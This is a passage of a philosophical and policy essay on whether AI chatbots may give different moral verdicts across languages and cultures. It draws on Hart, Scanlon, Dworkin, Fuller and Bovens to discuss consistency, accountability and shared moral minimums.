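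Philosophers draw a related distinction between forms of universalism. The most minimal form, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in Ethics* (1998), is the claim that ethical principles hold for everybody without exception. A more demanding form adds that they must prescribe the same thing for everybody. "Pay the taxes your country's law requires" is universal in the minimal sense, although people who follow it pay very different amounts. Sometimes people want the more demanding form. As *Universalism in Ethics* points out, discussions of human rights emphasise that all humans have the same rights, not merely that they all have some.

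### Like cases

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), placed the precept "treat like cases alike and different cases differently" at the centre of the idea of justice, but he thought it incomplete because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. He compared justice to tallness. A tall child may be no taller than a short man, so we cannot tell whether someone is tall until we know who they are being compared with. Similarly, we cannot tell whether a court has treated two people justly until we know which of their similarities and differences matter.

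R. M. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that moral language carries a similar requirement, which he called *universalizability*. If I call an act wrong, I must also call wrong any other act with exactly the same general features. General features are those one can describe without naming a particular person, place or thing, so "because this is France" cannot fully explain why something is wrong. However, a universal principle need not be simple. "Never lie" is universal, but so is "never lie to a patient who has asked for the truth and is calm enough to hear it".

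Hare also helped to introduce the idea that moral facts *supervene* on non-moral facts, which means that two things cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. In his example, we cannot say that St Francis was a good man but that another man, who behaved in exactly the same way in exactly the same circumstances, was not. Almost all moral philosophers accept supervenience.

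Together, these ideas require that if someone judges two cases differently, there must be a non-moral difference between the cases that can be described in general terms and that matters to the verdict. If there is no such difference, we can know that at least one of the verdicts is mistaken without knowing which.

Consistency allows plenty of variation between societies, because the same principle can support different verdicts in different circumstances. This may be true of the nomads who kill people too old to walk.

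### Fixed principles and local facts

T. M. Scanlon developed this thought in his chapter on relativism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As a *contractualist*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. As Everson explained in *A Unified Moral Terrain?* (2007), these principles are general conclusions about which reasons justify which actions, not rules such as "Don't steal". The same principles can require different actions where people have different expectations or live in different conditions. Scanlon called this view *parametric universalism*.

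A parameter is a value that one fills in before applying a formula. We can write the view as

verdict = *f*(case, local parameters)

Here *f* stands for the moral principles, which are the same everywhere. The case is what happened, such as who did what to whom. The local parameters are facts about the place or people, such as laws and customs, that change what the principles require there. A metaethical relativist thinks *f* itself differs between cultures, so two societies could agree on every fact, reach opposite verdicts, and both be right.

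The two views are easy to confuse because both allow an act to be wrong here and permissible there. Tilley separates them by distinguishing two ways a judgement can be relative to a culture. Its truth may be relative to the culture, as metaethical relativists think, or it may be true in the ordinary way but refer to a culture, as in "it is wrong for members of this culture to do that". Parametric universalism needs only the second kind of judgement.

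Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, uses privacy to explain why a local custom should affect what anyone ought to do. Everyone has reason to want some parts of life to be out of other people's sight, whatever the local conventions are. But we need conventions to settle which parts, and different conventions could do this equally well. Scanlon's *Principle of Established Practices* holds that it is wrong to violate a practice if it is widely accepted, it is not unfair or more burdensome than it has to be, and people need some practice of this kind to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want.

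This principle suggests another reading of Brey's evidence about Japan. If Japanese customs protect people from unwanted observation without any individual right to privacy, then Japan and Germany may meet the same three conditions through different practices. Reading a colleague's letters could wrong the colleague in either country, though which letters are off limits might differ.

Scanlon does not think all of morality works like this. We have reason to object to being killed, hurt or misled whether or not anyone around us accepts a principle against it. Conventions can still affect how such principles apply. For example, "I'll try to come" may be a promise in one town and a polite refusal in another, so a guest who says it with no intention of coming could mislead a host in the first town but not in the second.

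Laura Valentini gives a different reason for taking customs seriously. In *When in Rome* (2016), she writes that she dutifully queues for the bus in England, while in Italy the idea doesn't even occur to her. At formal dinners in Oxford and Cambridge she stands for grace, which she would never do at home. She asks whether she is morally obliged to do these things, and later, in *The Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, she bases such obligations on the "agency-respect" principle. As Nieswandt explains it in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, we have one general duty to respect other people's commitments, and particular duties, such as following a dress code, are instances of it. The general duty applies only if the commitments are genuine and morally permissible and respecting them is not too burdensome, and weightier considerations can override it.

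Valentini's principle covers more customs than Scanlon's. Nothing terrible would happen if diners stayed seated during grace, so Scanlon's principle may not require anyone to stand, but Valentini's gives guests some reason to. The two philosophers agree that a custom matters because of a principle that is not itself a local custom. That principle also limits which customs count.

### A gift for the teacher

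A principle for teachers might be that they should not accept anything people would reasonably take as buying favour. Its purpose is to let pupils and their parents trust the marks.

In one town, every family gives the teacher a small present at the end of the school year, and everyone understands it as thanks. In another, nobody gives teachers presents. On the last day of the year, a mother in each town offers the teacher a box of tea worth €15. The first teacher may accept, because nobody would think the mother was buying anything, but the second should decline, because other parents would wonder what the tea was for. The same principle applies in both towns, that a teacher should not accept a present that looks like an attempt to buy favour. The local parameter is what such a present ordinarily means there.

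The principle still rules out some gifts in both towns. If the mother offers the tea on the morning before the teacher marks her son's exam, the end-of-year custom does not cover it, and the teacher should decline. The same is true of an envelope containing a month's salary.

In a third town, families might customarily pay teachers for better marks. Even if this custom is as old and widespread as giving tea, it makes accepting the money worse, because everyone knows what the money is for. A system that applied the principle would use the custom as evidence of what the payment means and tell the teacher to refuse, while one that merely copied local practice would tell the teacher to accept.

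The hardest case is a mother who has recently moved from the town with the tea custom to the town without it. She means only to say thank you, but the principle concerns how people would reasonably take the gift, and the other parents do not know her customs. The teacher should probably explain this to her kindly, or share the tea with the whole staff. The customs that matter most are those of the people whose trust is at stake. If the teacher asks a chatbot what to do, the chatbot needs the school's location, and the language of the question is at most a clue to it.

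### Looking for a parameter in the paternity case

Several local facts could affect whether it is fair for the parents to demand a paternity test. If the girlfriend can easily get a court order establishing who the father is, the parents are asking for little more than the law already provides. They are also attaching a condition to a gift if nobody expects grandparents to pay, but they may be withholding something they owe if everyone does. Public support also matters, because a pregnant woman with no other income can hardly refuse the test.

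It isn't obvious which verdict these facts would favour in China. A strong expectation that grandparents will provide for a grandchild might make the refusal harsher, or it might give the grandparents a stronger claim to know that the child is theirs by descent. Anyone defending the Chinese verdict by appeal to local custom would have to say which custom and how it bears on the parents' demand.

In any case, none of these facts can differ between the English and Chinese versions, because translating the story does not move the family.

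The language of the question may be evidence of where the family lives, and AI models seem to draw such inferences. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, frequently cited China and Chinese policies when given moral dilemmas in Chinese, even when the question did not mention China. Such a guess will often be right. But a question in Chinese is better evidence about the person asking than about the people in the story, and it is weak evidence even of where the asker lives, since a person writing in Chinese may live in Vancouver.

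Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that makes this defence harder to sustain. They varied the language of the story separately from the language in which they told the model to reason. In the paternity case, the verdict followed the language of reasoning, whichever language the story was in, so the model could read the story in English and still side with the parents if it reasoned in Chinese. An instruction to reason like a native Chinese speaker describes the adviser and gives no information about where the family lives. Only an appraiser relativist could hold that the adviser's culture settles whether the parents are fair.

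Li and colleagues found that the severity of moral judgements by the models they tested varied with the language, but the ranking of moral priorities hardly changed. This looks like a change in the formula's *f*, since the local parameters stayed the same.

Local circumstances could still justify different verdicts about a family in Ghent and a family in Chengdu. They could also justify different advice to two sons, because what a son should do next depends on the courts and relatives he has to deal with. If a chatbot does not know where the family lives, it can ask, or explain which local facts would change its answer.

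### Whether the requirement is empty

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982) that the precept that like cases should be treated alike is redundant. To know whether two people are alike in the relevant way, we need a rule that specifies how to treat people of a certain description. Once we have that rule, we can apply it to each person separately, so comparing them adds nothing. Harman similarly argues that differences are morally significant only if they are significant under some principle.

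The formula makes the problem easy to see. Let *v*(*c*, *A*) be the verdict on case *c* in place *A*, and let *p*(*A*) be the list of local parameters there. If *f* is fixed, then for any two places *A* and *B*,

if *p*(*A*) = *p*(*B*), then *v*(*c*, *A*) = *v*(*c*, *B*) for every case *c*.

This formula constrains a system only where two places have the same list of parameters. If a provider can add anything to the list, including the name of the place, no two places will ever have the same list, and every pattern of verdicts will satisfy the formula. The provider could then present any inconsistency as the rule "in place *C*, do *X*".

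Hare's ban on proper names does not solve this problem. A provider could replace "in France" with "in countries whose capital lies on the Seine", which describes only France, and could replace the river's name with a description too. Requiring a verdict to rest on a general difference is therefore not enough to distinguish good adaptation from bad.

Westen is right that the precept "treat like cases alike" does not tell us which differences are relevant. Hart had already conceded this. But comparing cases can still be useful. Westen assumes that we have the rule and can apply it, whereas an auditor of an AI model usually has only the model's answers. If the model gives opposite verdicts on the same parents, the auditor learns that at least one verdict is mistaken, even if no one has settled the ethics of paternity tests.

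The precept also requires a provider to apply any excuse it gives wherever the same facts hold. Suppose the provider defends the Chinese verdict by saying that Chinese grandparents are expected to support the couple. It must then give the same verdict for families in Italy, or anywhere else, where people have the same expectation. If it will not, the expectation was not its reason. A rule of the form "In place *C*, do *X*" has no such consequences for other places, which is a good sign that it explains nothing.

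A provider might try to avoid this by adopting a vaguer rule, such as "answer as is appropriate in the user's culture". Everson points out, in discussing contractualism, that "Do not act on a reason that is morally disallowed" is a good principle, but no theory can use it to explain what morality disallows. Likewise, nobody can use a rule about what is appropriate to check whether an answer was appropriate. The principle about teachers' gifts is more useful. Applying it takes judgement, because it contains the word "reasonably", but it also identifies what to find out, namely what people in the town would take the gift to mean.

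### Checkerboard laws

Ronald Dworkin, in *Law's Empire* (1986), imagined a parliament that is divided over abortion and compromises by banning it for women born in even years and allowing it for women born in odd ones. He called such laws *checkerboard* laws. Almost everyone finds this law absurd, even though each side gets half of what it wants and people who think abortion is murder should prefer half a ban to none. Dworkin argues that the parliament lacks *integrity*, because it must endorse a principle to justify one half of the law and reject the same principle to justify the other.

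A provider that favours equality in English and family loyalty in Chinese seems to be in the same position. It cannot defend the English verdict by claiming that equality matters more in this dispute, because it would have to deny that to defend the Chinese one. The objection also applies to a provider that splits its verdicts on purpose, as a fair compromise between its markets.

When a chatbot calls the parents unfair, it makes a judgement, and the same provider is responsible for that judgement in both languages. The provider might reply that countries have different abortion laws and nobody accuses the world of lacking integrity. But the world has no single parliament, so each country has to defend only the law it makes. A chatbot can report these laws without reconciling them, because reporting a law does not endorse it.

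Dworkin's objection applies only to matters of principle. Nobody minds if a city allows parking on one side of the street on even dates and on the other on odd dates. Similarly, a provider needs no deep reason for making its chatbot more formal in German than in Danish.

### Doubts about fixed principles

The argument so far has assumed a fixed *f*. *Particularists*, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, doubt that there is one. Dancy argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if you stole the book from the library. If all moral reasons behave like this, any principle that assigns a fixed weight to a feature will fail somewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral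 Particularism*, there is little room for moral principles if particularism is true.

Scanlon's principles are less vulnerable to this than simple rules are, because he thinks many of them are only *schemas*. Suppose I assure you that I will do something, knowing that you want the assurance and may rely on it. This is normally a conclusive reason to do it. But there is an exception if breaking my word is the only way to help a third person in serious need. Scanlon does not think anyone can specify in advance how serious the need must be, so we have to judge each case by weighing the need against the damage that such an exception would do to everyone's ability to give and rely on assurances. The answer therefore depends on the context, but we can use the principle to tell which parts of the context matter.

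A particularist could fairly respond that a principle that leaves so much open is hardly fixed. This openness also makes a system's behaviour harder to check, since the more a principle leaves to judgement, the harder it is to show that someone has misapplied it.

Still, particularism does not defend the two paternity verdicts. Dancy denies that a feature must have the same effect in two different cases, but he accepts supervenience, the view that two cases alike in every respect cannot deserve different verdicts. If anything, particularists demand more attention to the details of the case, and the details of this family are the same in both languages.

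Scanlon emphasises a further, practical reason for having principles. People want others to leave their private lives alone, and they also want to be confident that others will do so. They can have this confidence only if others accept principles that rule out intrusion. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about her family has a similar interest in knowing beforehand how it will treat her question. She could not know this if the chatbot were unpredictable, even if it handled every question correctly.

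### When the principle itself is in dispute

A local difference is relevant only if some principle explains why it matters without relying on the name of the place. The difference must be a fact about the people the verdict concerns or affects, and it must matter in the same way wherever else it occurs.

Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same local facts. Suppose a teacher can give the last place in a class to her nephew or to a stranger with slightly better marks. People in one culture may think she would wrong the stranger by choosing her nephew, while people in another may think she would wrong her family by not choosing him. The two groups may agree completely about what each choice would mean to everyone involved but disagree about how much loyalty to relatives should count, which is a disagreement about *f*.

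Not everything in *f* can become a local parameter. If the weight of loyalty became one, the fixed principle would be to follow the principles of one's own society, which, as Harman notes in discussing the philosopher Richard Brandt, may itself be a universal principle. But this principle needs a defence like any other, and it is not very plausible without limits, because teachers in the third town would have to sell marks. Valentini's version avoids this by requiring that the commitments we respect be morally permissible, but judging what is permissible requires a standard that does not come from the local culture.

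Other philosophers have looked for a middle position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot held that human nature makes some moral judgements objectively true, such as that the Nazis' attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but does not settle every dispute. Where it does not, a judgement might be true by one society's standards and false by another's. Martha Nussbaum argued that all people share certain concerns, such as fear, bodily appetite and the distribution of resources, and that there is a virtue for handling each of them well. She conceded that a virtue may sometimes have more than one correct account, and that the right one may depend on a community's practices.

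Objectivists can hold that two conflicting practices are both permissible in some limited cases. This does not make truth relative, because the claim that both are permissible would itself be objectively true. Scanlon also allows that some moral questions may have no definite answer, because there may be no fact about which of the competing reasons is sufficient.

The paternity case may be like this, and reasonable people could side with either the parents or the girlfriend. As with value pluralism, that would be a reason to tell users in both languages that the question is open rather than give them opposite verdicts.

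A provider could instead promise only to justify its answers by the same standard to everyone they affect, but philosophers also disagree about what that standard should be. Gerald Gaus holds that every citizen must have sufficient reason, by their own values, to prefer a moral principle to having no principle at all. Scanlon objects that a single person who thinks that some people do not deserve help could then block any requirement to help them. He thinks we must also weigh the reasons of those who need the help. If the parents think that a recovering addict deserves nothing from them, Gaus's standard may excuse them from any duty to support her, while Scanlon's would weigh her need against their reasons for refusing. Scanlon admits that his preference for his own standard is, in a broad sense, a moral view. A provider that adopts either standard is therefore also taking a moral position,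 and owes an explanation to people who would have chosen the other.

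## What accountability requires when behaviour varies

A provider may owe people an explanation but never have to give one. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens addresses this problem by defining accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

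Suppose the girlfriend in the paternity case learns of the Chinese verdict and complains to a consumer regulator. The provider would first have to tell the regulator what its system did and why. The regulator could then question whether that account was adequate. It would reach a judgement, and the provider might have to pay a fine or change its model. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences is essential, even if the forum never imposes any, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but they often get people redress.

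This definition excludes transparency and consultation, which are often mistaken for accountability. Transparency helps a forum do its work, but a provider can publish its rules without anyone in particular scrutinising them. Consultation comes too early, because asking people in thirty countries what they want from a chatbot does not make the provider answer to any of them for what the chatbot later does.

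### Rules that people can know

A forum also needs a standard for judging the conduct. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who repeatedly tries and fails to make law, and drew eight requirements from his failures. Rules must be general, public, clear, consistent with each other, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They must apply only to future conduct, and officials must apply them as announced, a requirement Fuller called *congruence*.

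It matters that rules are public, even when secret ones would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) explains that laws both guide citizens and instruct officials what to do when citizens disobey. A secret law can still instruct officials without guiding citizens. Similarly, hidden instructions may steer a chatbot exactly as a company intends while its users have no idea what to expect.

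Hart objected that Fuller's requirements are only principles of efficiency, and that by the same reasoning poisoning would have an inner morality. The requirements do leave the content of a rule open. A provider could publish the rule "in family disputes, favour equality in English and loyalty in Chinese", keep it for years and apply it faithfully. That rule would meet Fuller's requirements, but the provider would still have to justify it to Bovens's forum. Bovens's account also depends on Fuller's requirements, because without fixed public rules a provider could invent a new standard to excuse each verdict.

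Fuller thought that general rules do not suit every task, and contrasted them with managerial direction. A provider's instructions to its model look more like managerial direction than law. But users are not the provider's staff, and they rely on what the provider tells them about the system, so Fuller's requirements apply at least to those statements.

Together, the two accounts imply that accountability for an AI system needs five things:

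1. a stated standard, by which the forum can judge;
2. a record of which version and instructions were in force, so that the provider can report what happened;
3. a reason for each difference in treatment, so that it can justify what happened;
4. a named responsible party, who has to answer and bear the consequences;
5. a way to contest the result, so that an affected person can set the process going.

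### A stated standard

A provider whose model gives different answers to different users can still state its standard, as long as the standard specifies what the answers depend on. A rule to state the law of the user's country does this. Where the rules themselves differ, the provider can publish the local ones too. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests that models used worldwide could follow a common set of rules, written in public, with local additions. He thinks a single global settlement would rarely win recognition everywhere.

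Variation causes trouble when nobody has stated the standard behind it. If a model picked up its Chinese verdict from training text, the provider has no Chinese rule to publish. If the provider then tells the girlfriend that the verdict suits Chinese norms, it is announcing the standard after the event, as Rex might have done. No provider can write down every implicit norm its model has absorbed, but it could publish which kinds of answer it allows to vary and which facts may change them. Any other difference would then count against the provider.

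Publishing a rule does not guarantee congruence either. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the choice of interpretive strategy can substantially alter a model's behaviour even when the rule and the scenario stay the same. A model might, for example, follow a rule's literal words or its purpose. The same rule to "respect family relationships" could therefore lead a model to support the parents in one language and the couple in another. Someone would have to test the rule on worked examples in each language to find out whether this happens.

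A uniform standard can fail because the people who live under it had no part in setting it. Li and Freeborn (2025), in *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability*, argue that laws such as the European Union's AI Act export assumptions from Western legal traditions, and that other countries must conform to standards they "did not co-produce". The same objection applies to a rulebook that a company writes in San Francisco and enforces identically in Nairobi, even if it meets all eight of Fuller's requirements.

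Abiri calls such formal virtues *thin legality*. *Thick legality* also requires that a political community wrote the rules, and that people can understand the reasons for them and challenge them. He cites research in China in which thin legality alone made respondents see policies, even censorship of online speech, as more legitimate, though signs of fair procedure had a larger effect. Abiri calls power legitimate when the people subject to it believe it is rightful. The research therefore shows what people will accept, which may include rules that nobody could justify to them.

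Kenyans who had no say in the rulebook could still hold the provider to it if a Kenyan forum had the power to question the provider and impose consequences. But if the forum could judge only whether the provider had followed the rulebook, it could not help Kenyans who thought the rulebook itself was wrong.

### A record of what was running

In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of thirty experts and argue that accountability depends on *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which a system acted, including the model version, the data and the approvals. Providers often replace their models, so the version that advised the son in March may no longer be available when a regulator asks about it in September.

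Cultural adaptation gives providers more configurations to record. A provider with four model versions in service and separate instructions for thirty countries has 120 combinations, before counting the language of the conversation or the information stored about the user. This is mostly an inconvenience, since computers can keep such records easily. Abiri recommends public logs of changes, with advance notice of important ones, and a provider could keep a separate log for each country.

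Privacy is a harder problem. Jenkins and colleagues warn that the logs that make a system accountable can become a form of surveillance. Cultural adaptation makes this worse because the fact an auditor needs is often the most sensitive one. If a chatbot changed its answer because it guessed that the user belonged to a religious minority, the log has to include that guess, and a government that persecutes the minority may demand to see it. Jenkins and colleagues suggest restricting access by role, disclosing records selectively and keeping routine data for less time than evidence that regulators need. They also think the right balance between accountability and privacy is partly a moral question, which engineers cannot settle alone.

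A system that behaves the same way in every country still needs records, because its behaviour may change over time. Fuller's requirement of stability concerns this kind of change. A provider that altered its rules every week would violate that requirement, even if the rules were the same everywhere.

### A reason for each difference

Bovens requires an actor to justify its conduct as well as explain it, but with AI models there is often only an explanation. The Turkish documents in the training text may well explain why GPT-4o-mini sided with Türkiye over the Aegean islands when asked in Turkish, but they give nobody in Türkiye or Greece a reason to accept the answer. The provider also cannot rely on the reason the model gives when asked. That reason will be fluent, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that an explanation must be faithful to how the system behaved to support accountability.

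*The Rule of Law and Equality* sets a demanding test for the reasons that states give. Officials may distinguish between people only if they can justify it to all concerned by *public reasons*, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. These are roughly reasons that citizens with different religions and philosophies could all accept. The test helps with Westen's problem because it offers a way to decide which differences are relevant. In the paternity case, those concerned include the girlfriend, so it is not enough that most Chinese readers would side with the parents. But Rawls developed the idea for citizens who share a constitution, and it is less clear what counts as a public reason between a Californian company and a family in Chengdu.

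Local practice can also be a bad reason for an AI system to behave differently. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should follow, warns that a model adapted to a place where officials enforce the law selectively would come under pressure to help users "manage" informal payments. Such help would also damage accountability outside the AI system, since people often bribe officials not to apply the announced rule.

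Where individual explanations are impractical, Abiri would accept published principles for the whole system, with short letters of explanation when the consequences are serious. A provider could similarly give one reason for each type of difference instead of explaining every answer. For example, it might explain that its advice varies by country because only some countries allow courts to order a paternity test.

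Hart's precept also requires treating different cases differently, so a provider whose system treats everyone identically must still explain why it ignores any difference that matters. Jenkins and colleagues note that ideas of fairness vary between legal and cultural settings, and conclude that an accountable system must state which one it applies. A lender that considers only income, for example, has chosen a conception of fairness even if it has never written it down.

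### Someone who has to answer

Outsiders often cannot tell who in an organisation contributed what to its conduct, which Bovens calls the *problem of many hands*. The problem is severe in AI systems because the parts of one system may come from different companies, and localisation adds translators and local advisers. If the son used a family counselling service built on another company's model, the service could sincerely blame the model, and the model's provider could sincerely blame the service's instructions.

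Unplanned variation makes it even harder to find who is at fault, because nobody decided on it. One solution Bovens describes is to hold the whole organisation to account, as courts often do, without first finding the individual at fault. This seems right for AI. A provider can answer for differences that arose in training, whether or not anyone there intended them, and a deployer can answer for differences that its instructions produce. An auditor can often tell these apart by removing the deployer's instructions and asking the same question again. Sometimes training and instructions will produce a difference together, and then both the provider and the deployer should have to answer for it.

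The party that answers for a model's behaviour must also be able to correct it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective human oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. A local partner in Jakarta that handles complaints about a model it cannot retrain lacks at least the power to intervene. If the provider names only that partner as responsible, complaints will probably go no further than the partner.

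### A way to contest the result

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that Fuller's eight principles need a matching list of procedural ones. Prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, for example, wanted a hearing where they could answer the evidence against them, and clear public rules would not have given them one. Abiri adapts this to AI, arguing that people need an easy way to complain, an impartial review by a published deadline, and remedies that correct the outcome and, where necessary, the rule. He adds that a company's silence should not count as a refusal.

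Cultural variation makes accountability harder because most people see only their own answer. Someone who asks about the war in Ukraine in Sango has no way of knowing that the model leans further towards Ukraine in other languages. If only individual users could complain, many arbitrary differences would therefore go unreported. Researchers and consumer groups that compare answers across languages also need a right to complain, and reviewers need access to the records. A right limited to users would also exclude the girlfriend, whose dispute the chatbot judged although she had never used it.

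Uniform behaviour makes some errors harder to contest, because an auditor who compares a model's answers across languages will find no discrepancy if it makes the same mistake in every one.

### Several forums for one act

Public bodies usually answer to many forums at once, which Bovens calls the *problem of many eyes*. Courts apply the law, professional bodies apply their own codes, and voters apply whatever standards they choose. These forums also ask for different information, so they often judge the same conduct differently.

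A worldwide provider has this problem in every country. Suppose a man in a country that outlaws gay relationships asks a chatbot whether to come out to his family. The chatbot warns him about the law, helps him think about how his parents might react, and tells him about a support group abroad. The national regulator may decide that the answer promotes a crime. Even the local community is not a single forum, because a religious council may condemn the answer as an attack on the family while other gay people in the same town are grateful for it. If the chatbot had refused to help, the public in the provider's own country might have been outraged.

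No answer would satisfy all of these people, but accountability does not require their approval. The provider can explain to each forum what it prioritised and accept the consequences, which may include losing access to the market. Several forums can even be better than one. In what Bovens calls the constitutional perspective, accountability exists to prevent abuses of power, and independent institutions do this by checking and balancing each other. But he warns that piling up forums can lead to overly strict control, which turns agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies. A provider that had to please every forum in the world might train its chatbot to say as little as possible.

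A provider that answers to several forums is not really accountable if it can choose which of them counts. It might tell critics at home that it has to respect local norms, and tell local critics that it has to follow its global policy. Each reply sounds reasonable unless someone compares it with the other. Forums can prevent this only if the provider has to give them all the same record and reasons, and if none of them loses its authority when another approves the conduct.

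The provider must also be unable to opt out of being held accountable. Bovens distinguishes *vertical* accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor, from *horizontal* accountability, which is largely voluntary. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that the company set up to review its decisions about users' posts, illustrates the difficulty with voluntary accountability. According to Abiri, such bodies have improved transparency, but because they depend on the company, they may have limited independence and access to data, and the company may not fully act on their decisions. He concludes that a provider should not control its reviewer's jurisdiction.

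Differences between governments can also give companies a choice of who judges them. Li and Freeborn contrast the European Union's strict rules with the more flexible approaches of China and the United States, and warn that rival blocs may enforce different standards. A company that sells a chatbot in Europe is subject to European law there, but it can choose where to launch a product first and where to keep the staff and records that a regulator would want.

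A forum with real power may still be a bad one. If an authoritarian state can punish a provider for what its chatbot tells people about their rulers, that provider is accountable in Bovens's sense, possibly more so than any company in California. Bovens assesses the quality of such an arrangement separately, and two of his tests are whether it helps citizens control those in power and whether it curbs abuse. An arrangement that punishes accurate answers fails both, so a provider cannot meet its obligations to a country's people just by satisfying their government.

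### Arbitrary decisions in one place and everywhere

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that people generally have a right against arbitrary decisions. They discuss automated hiring and lending systems, and consider several meanings of "arbitrary".

Calling a decision "arbitrary" might mean that it is unpredictable, but applicants are entitled to a predictable decision only in special circumstances, such as when they have relied on criteria the employer announced. It might instead mean that no rules constrain the decision, but an algorithm follows rules and can reproduce its results. That second reply is weaker for chatbots, which usually pick their words partly at random.

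The most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is unreasonable, meaning that the decision does not serve even the employer's own aims. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will miss good candidates, which is bad for the business, but Creel and Hellman see no reason to think that the manager owes it to applicants to run the business well. They respond in the same way to the precept that like cases should be treated alike. Following Westen, they say that applicants are alike only relative to some purpose, so a tool that treats like applicants differently is serving its purpose badly. Rejecting people because of their race wrongs them, but not because it is arbitrary, and it may even serve the employer's aims. Creel and Hellman make an exception for criminal justice, where people have other rights that require decisions not to be arbitrary.

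They reach a different conclusion when one system decides for many employers. The manager's fondness for purple shoelaces loses an applicant one job. But suppose a screening tool's training data included only a few graduates of some college, they happened to be terrible employees, and the tool learned to reject everyone from that college. If most employers use the tool, those graduates may be unable to find work anywhere in the sector. This worry is realistic, since more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening product, HireVue. Competing companies' tools can have the same effect if they are trained on similar data.

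Exclusion on this scale does serious harm, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even serving employers' interests may not be a good enough one. Creel and Hellman therefore want decisions to be less uniform. In their example, ten of a thousand applicants are well qualified. One model identifies all of them except Juan, and an equally accurate model identifies all of them except Alice. Juan never gets an interview if every employer uses the first model, but picking one of the two at random for each decision gives both applicants a chance, with little or no loss to employers.

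This argument counts against making a globally used model uniform, because its mistakes would then fall on the same kinds of people in every country. But variation by language does not spread mistakes as random selection does. Someone who always writes in Sango gets the model's Sango behaviour from every service built on it. Speakers of each language could therefore face their own version of the exclusion Creel and Hellman describe.

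The argument applies less strongly to advice than to hiring, because a son who gets bad advice about his parents can ask someone else. Creel and Hellman accept that the harm depends on how important the opportunity is and how widely people are excluded from it. Both could be considerable if landlords in forty countries used one model to choose tenants.

If Creel and Hellman are right, the girlfriend cannot complain merely because the model would have given another verdict in English. Their argument is persuasive for private employers, who owe applicants little. But a provider that publishes a standard invites people to rely on it, and that may give them a claim, although Creel and Hellman doubt that reliance usually binds an employer. An arbitrary difference is also evidence of a mistake, even if it wrongs no one, and a provider that can give no reason for it has failed to account for its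 conduct.

Random selection can be accountable. An employer could announce that it chooses at random between equally accurate models, record which one made each decision, and defend this as a fair way to share out scarce interviews. That defence would not work for the paternity verdicts, because moral judgements are not scarce, and handing out opposite verdicts at random would resemble Dworkin's checkerboard law.

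## Shared limits with room for local difference

The most common answer to the dilemma is to set minimum rules that apply everywhere and let communities differ beyond those rules. Each of these rules is a *shared limit*, which no local adaptation may override. For example, a provider might let its chatbot's advice on family disputes vary between Ghent and Chengdu, but forbid it to help anyone in either city forge a paternity test. OpenAI's published red lines are shared limits.

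Almost everyone finds this reasonable, partly because it leaves so much undecided. Someone still has to find the minimum, decide who may vary what above it, and settle conflicts between it and local norms. Philosophers, lawyers and business ethicists have all developed versions of the idea, and they differ most about how to find the minimum.

### Where the minimum comes from

The political philosopher Michael Walzer opens *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of a march in Prague in 1989. Some marchers carried signs with only the word "Truth" or "Justice" on them. Walzer knew at once that they wanted their leaders to stop lying and the police to stop arresting people arbitrarily. He did not know how they thought a country should share out medical care, and he would have left that to them. He calls the part of morality he shared with the marchers *thin*, and the detailed morality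 of a particular society, with its own history and meanings, *thick*.

Walzer thinks people learn a thick morality first, rather than building it on a thin one. They notice that part of it overlaps with other people's only when something like the Prague march draws their attention to it. The minimum therefore consists mostly of prohibitions that many societies have reached separately, such as those on murder, torture and tyranny. Each society settles everything else for itself. Outsiders may criticise a government that breaches the minimum, but Walzer proposes no body to decide whether it has.

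John Rawls needed a fuller agreement, because he wanted principles on which the citizens of one democracy could base their constitution. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that people with incompatible religions and philosophies can accept the same principles for different reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus* and distinguished it from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other only while neither side could win, but parties to an overlapping consensus would keep to it even if they became dominant. They may live by any reasonable doctrine, and they settle disputes about basic justice by public reasons.

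Rawls counts people as "reasonable" only if they already accept fair cooperation with those who disagree with them. He did not expect every country to meet this standard. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he proposed a much shorter list of rights for relations between countries, including life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, and formal equality, which he explained as treating similar cases similarly. If Rawls is right, the objection to arbitrary inconsistency is part of this minimum.

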